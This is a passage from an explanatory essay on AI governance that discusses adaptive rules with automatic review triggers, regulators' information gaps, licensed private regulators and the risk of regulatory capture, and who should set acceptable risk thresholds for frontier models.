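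Schrepel wants reviews to start automatically, without anyone having to decide that one is due, when a measurement crosses a set threshold, such as a certain number of harmful incidents or level of cost to small companies. He would also let a group of governments representing at least 35 percent of the EU's population demand a review. Regulators would then have to propose a change or explain why none was needed.

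These triggers would only start a review. They would weaken the Commission's control over the agenda but leave its veto in place, because it could still decide that no change was needed. A stronger kind of trigger changes the rule itself, as in American unemployment insurance.

Schrepel compares adaptive rules to traffic lights in Amsterdam, where sensors detect waiting cyclists and change the signal sooner. This doesn't confuse drivers, because red still means stop. He concludes that a rule can change without leaving people unsure of their duties, as long as they know what will trigger a change and what that change will be.

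The analogy leaves out lobbying and cheating. Nobody gains much by manipulating a traffic light, but an AI company might save a great deal by keeping a test score just below a trigger, as Nvidia did with its chips. Triggers can also fail when conditions differ from what their authors expected. The unemployment program extended benefits only if unemployment was high and higher than in the previous two years. By late 2010 unemployment had been high for so long that it no longer counted as rising, and several states were about to lose the extra weeks of benefits while millions were still out of work. Congress had to let states compare with an earlier year.

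Some AI companies already use triggers in their own safety policies, though they can rewrite those policies. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. A law could also make uncertainty enough to set off the trigger, which would give companies less reason to produce inconclusive tests. But someone outside the company would need to judge the evidence.

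### Regulators who know less than the companies

Delegation works only if the regulator can tell when a rule needs changing. Hadfield argues that AI makes this unusually difficult. Officials can buy a car and crash-test it, but most knowledge about how advanced models behave is held by the companies that build them. Outsiders can send questions to a model, but they can't see how often real users ask something similar or whether the company has changed the model since the test.

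The registration scheme is meant to reduce this gap. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computation and data they had used, what tests they had run and what risks they knew about. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before buying access to it, so the government could stop sales of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. This would give one agency great power over a company's income, so supporters would need to say who could overrule a suspension and how fast.

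Schrepel points out that regulators can count accidents and estimate the cost of compliance, but they never see the products that a rule discouraged people from building. A regulator who follows the evidence may therefore underestimate the harm a strict rule does. Schrepel suggests comparing countries with different rules, surveying investors about projects they abandoned, and temporarily exempting some companies to see what they build.

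Small companies could also struggle with rules that keep changing, because they have no legal department to track the changes. Schrepel replies that obsolete rules also cost small companies money, and that regulators can give them longer deadlines or exempt them. The problem is minor for rules on frontier models, since hardly any small company trains one.

### Letting private regulators compete

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, go further and propose moving the technical work out of government. In their "regulatory market", the government sets a required outcome, such as that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It then licenses several private companies to work out the tests and safety measures. Each AI developer must choose one of these regulators and follow its requirements. The government checks the regulators' results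 and can take away their licenses.

Private regulators could update their tests every month without any veto player's approval, and could pay engineers more than a government can. The FRONTIER Act would move toward this model with licensed assessors for the largest developers, though the bill does not let them replace the duties it imposes.

Developers may choose whichever regulator asks least of them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage investments picked and paid the agencies that rated those investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Hadfield proposes that governments supervise the regulators, but officials who can't judge a model may also struggle to judge whether somebody else has tested it properly. Supervision would be easiest where harm is frequent and visible, as with self-driving car accidents, and hardest for a catastrophe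 that has never happened.

Ordinary agencies can also come to depend on the companies they supervise. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Delegating rules to an agency makes them faster to update, but it gives up some of the protection that several veto players offer against such dependence.

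### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Setting a threshold determines how much danger the public must accept and how much companies must pay to reduce it, even though it looks like a technical task. Hadfield argues that current AI rules already leave too many of these decisions to private bodies. For example, the AI Act relies on industry-led standards organizations to define what a proper risk-management system involves.

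A legislature can make the political choice itself and delegate the rest. It could decide that developers must not release models that substantially help people make biological weapons, and let an agency decide which models to test for this and how. Similarly, delegated acts in EU law can't change the essential elements of a law. The Commission can change the computing threshold but not the Act's definition of an AI system. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models before the Act passed. A change that large would now need a new law.

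In practice, it is hard to separate technical updates from political decisions. Setting a threshold at 10²⁸ might leave the duties for frontier models in law but apply them to almost nobody, which would be a political decision made with a technical power. Legislators could guard against this by requiring their approval for any change larger than a factor of ten. A cautious safety advocate would want the opposite of the FRONTIER Act's limit, under which an official could only raise the threshold.
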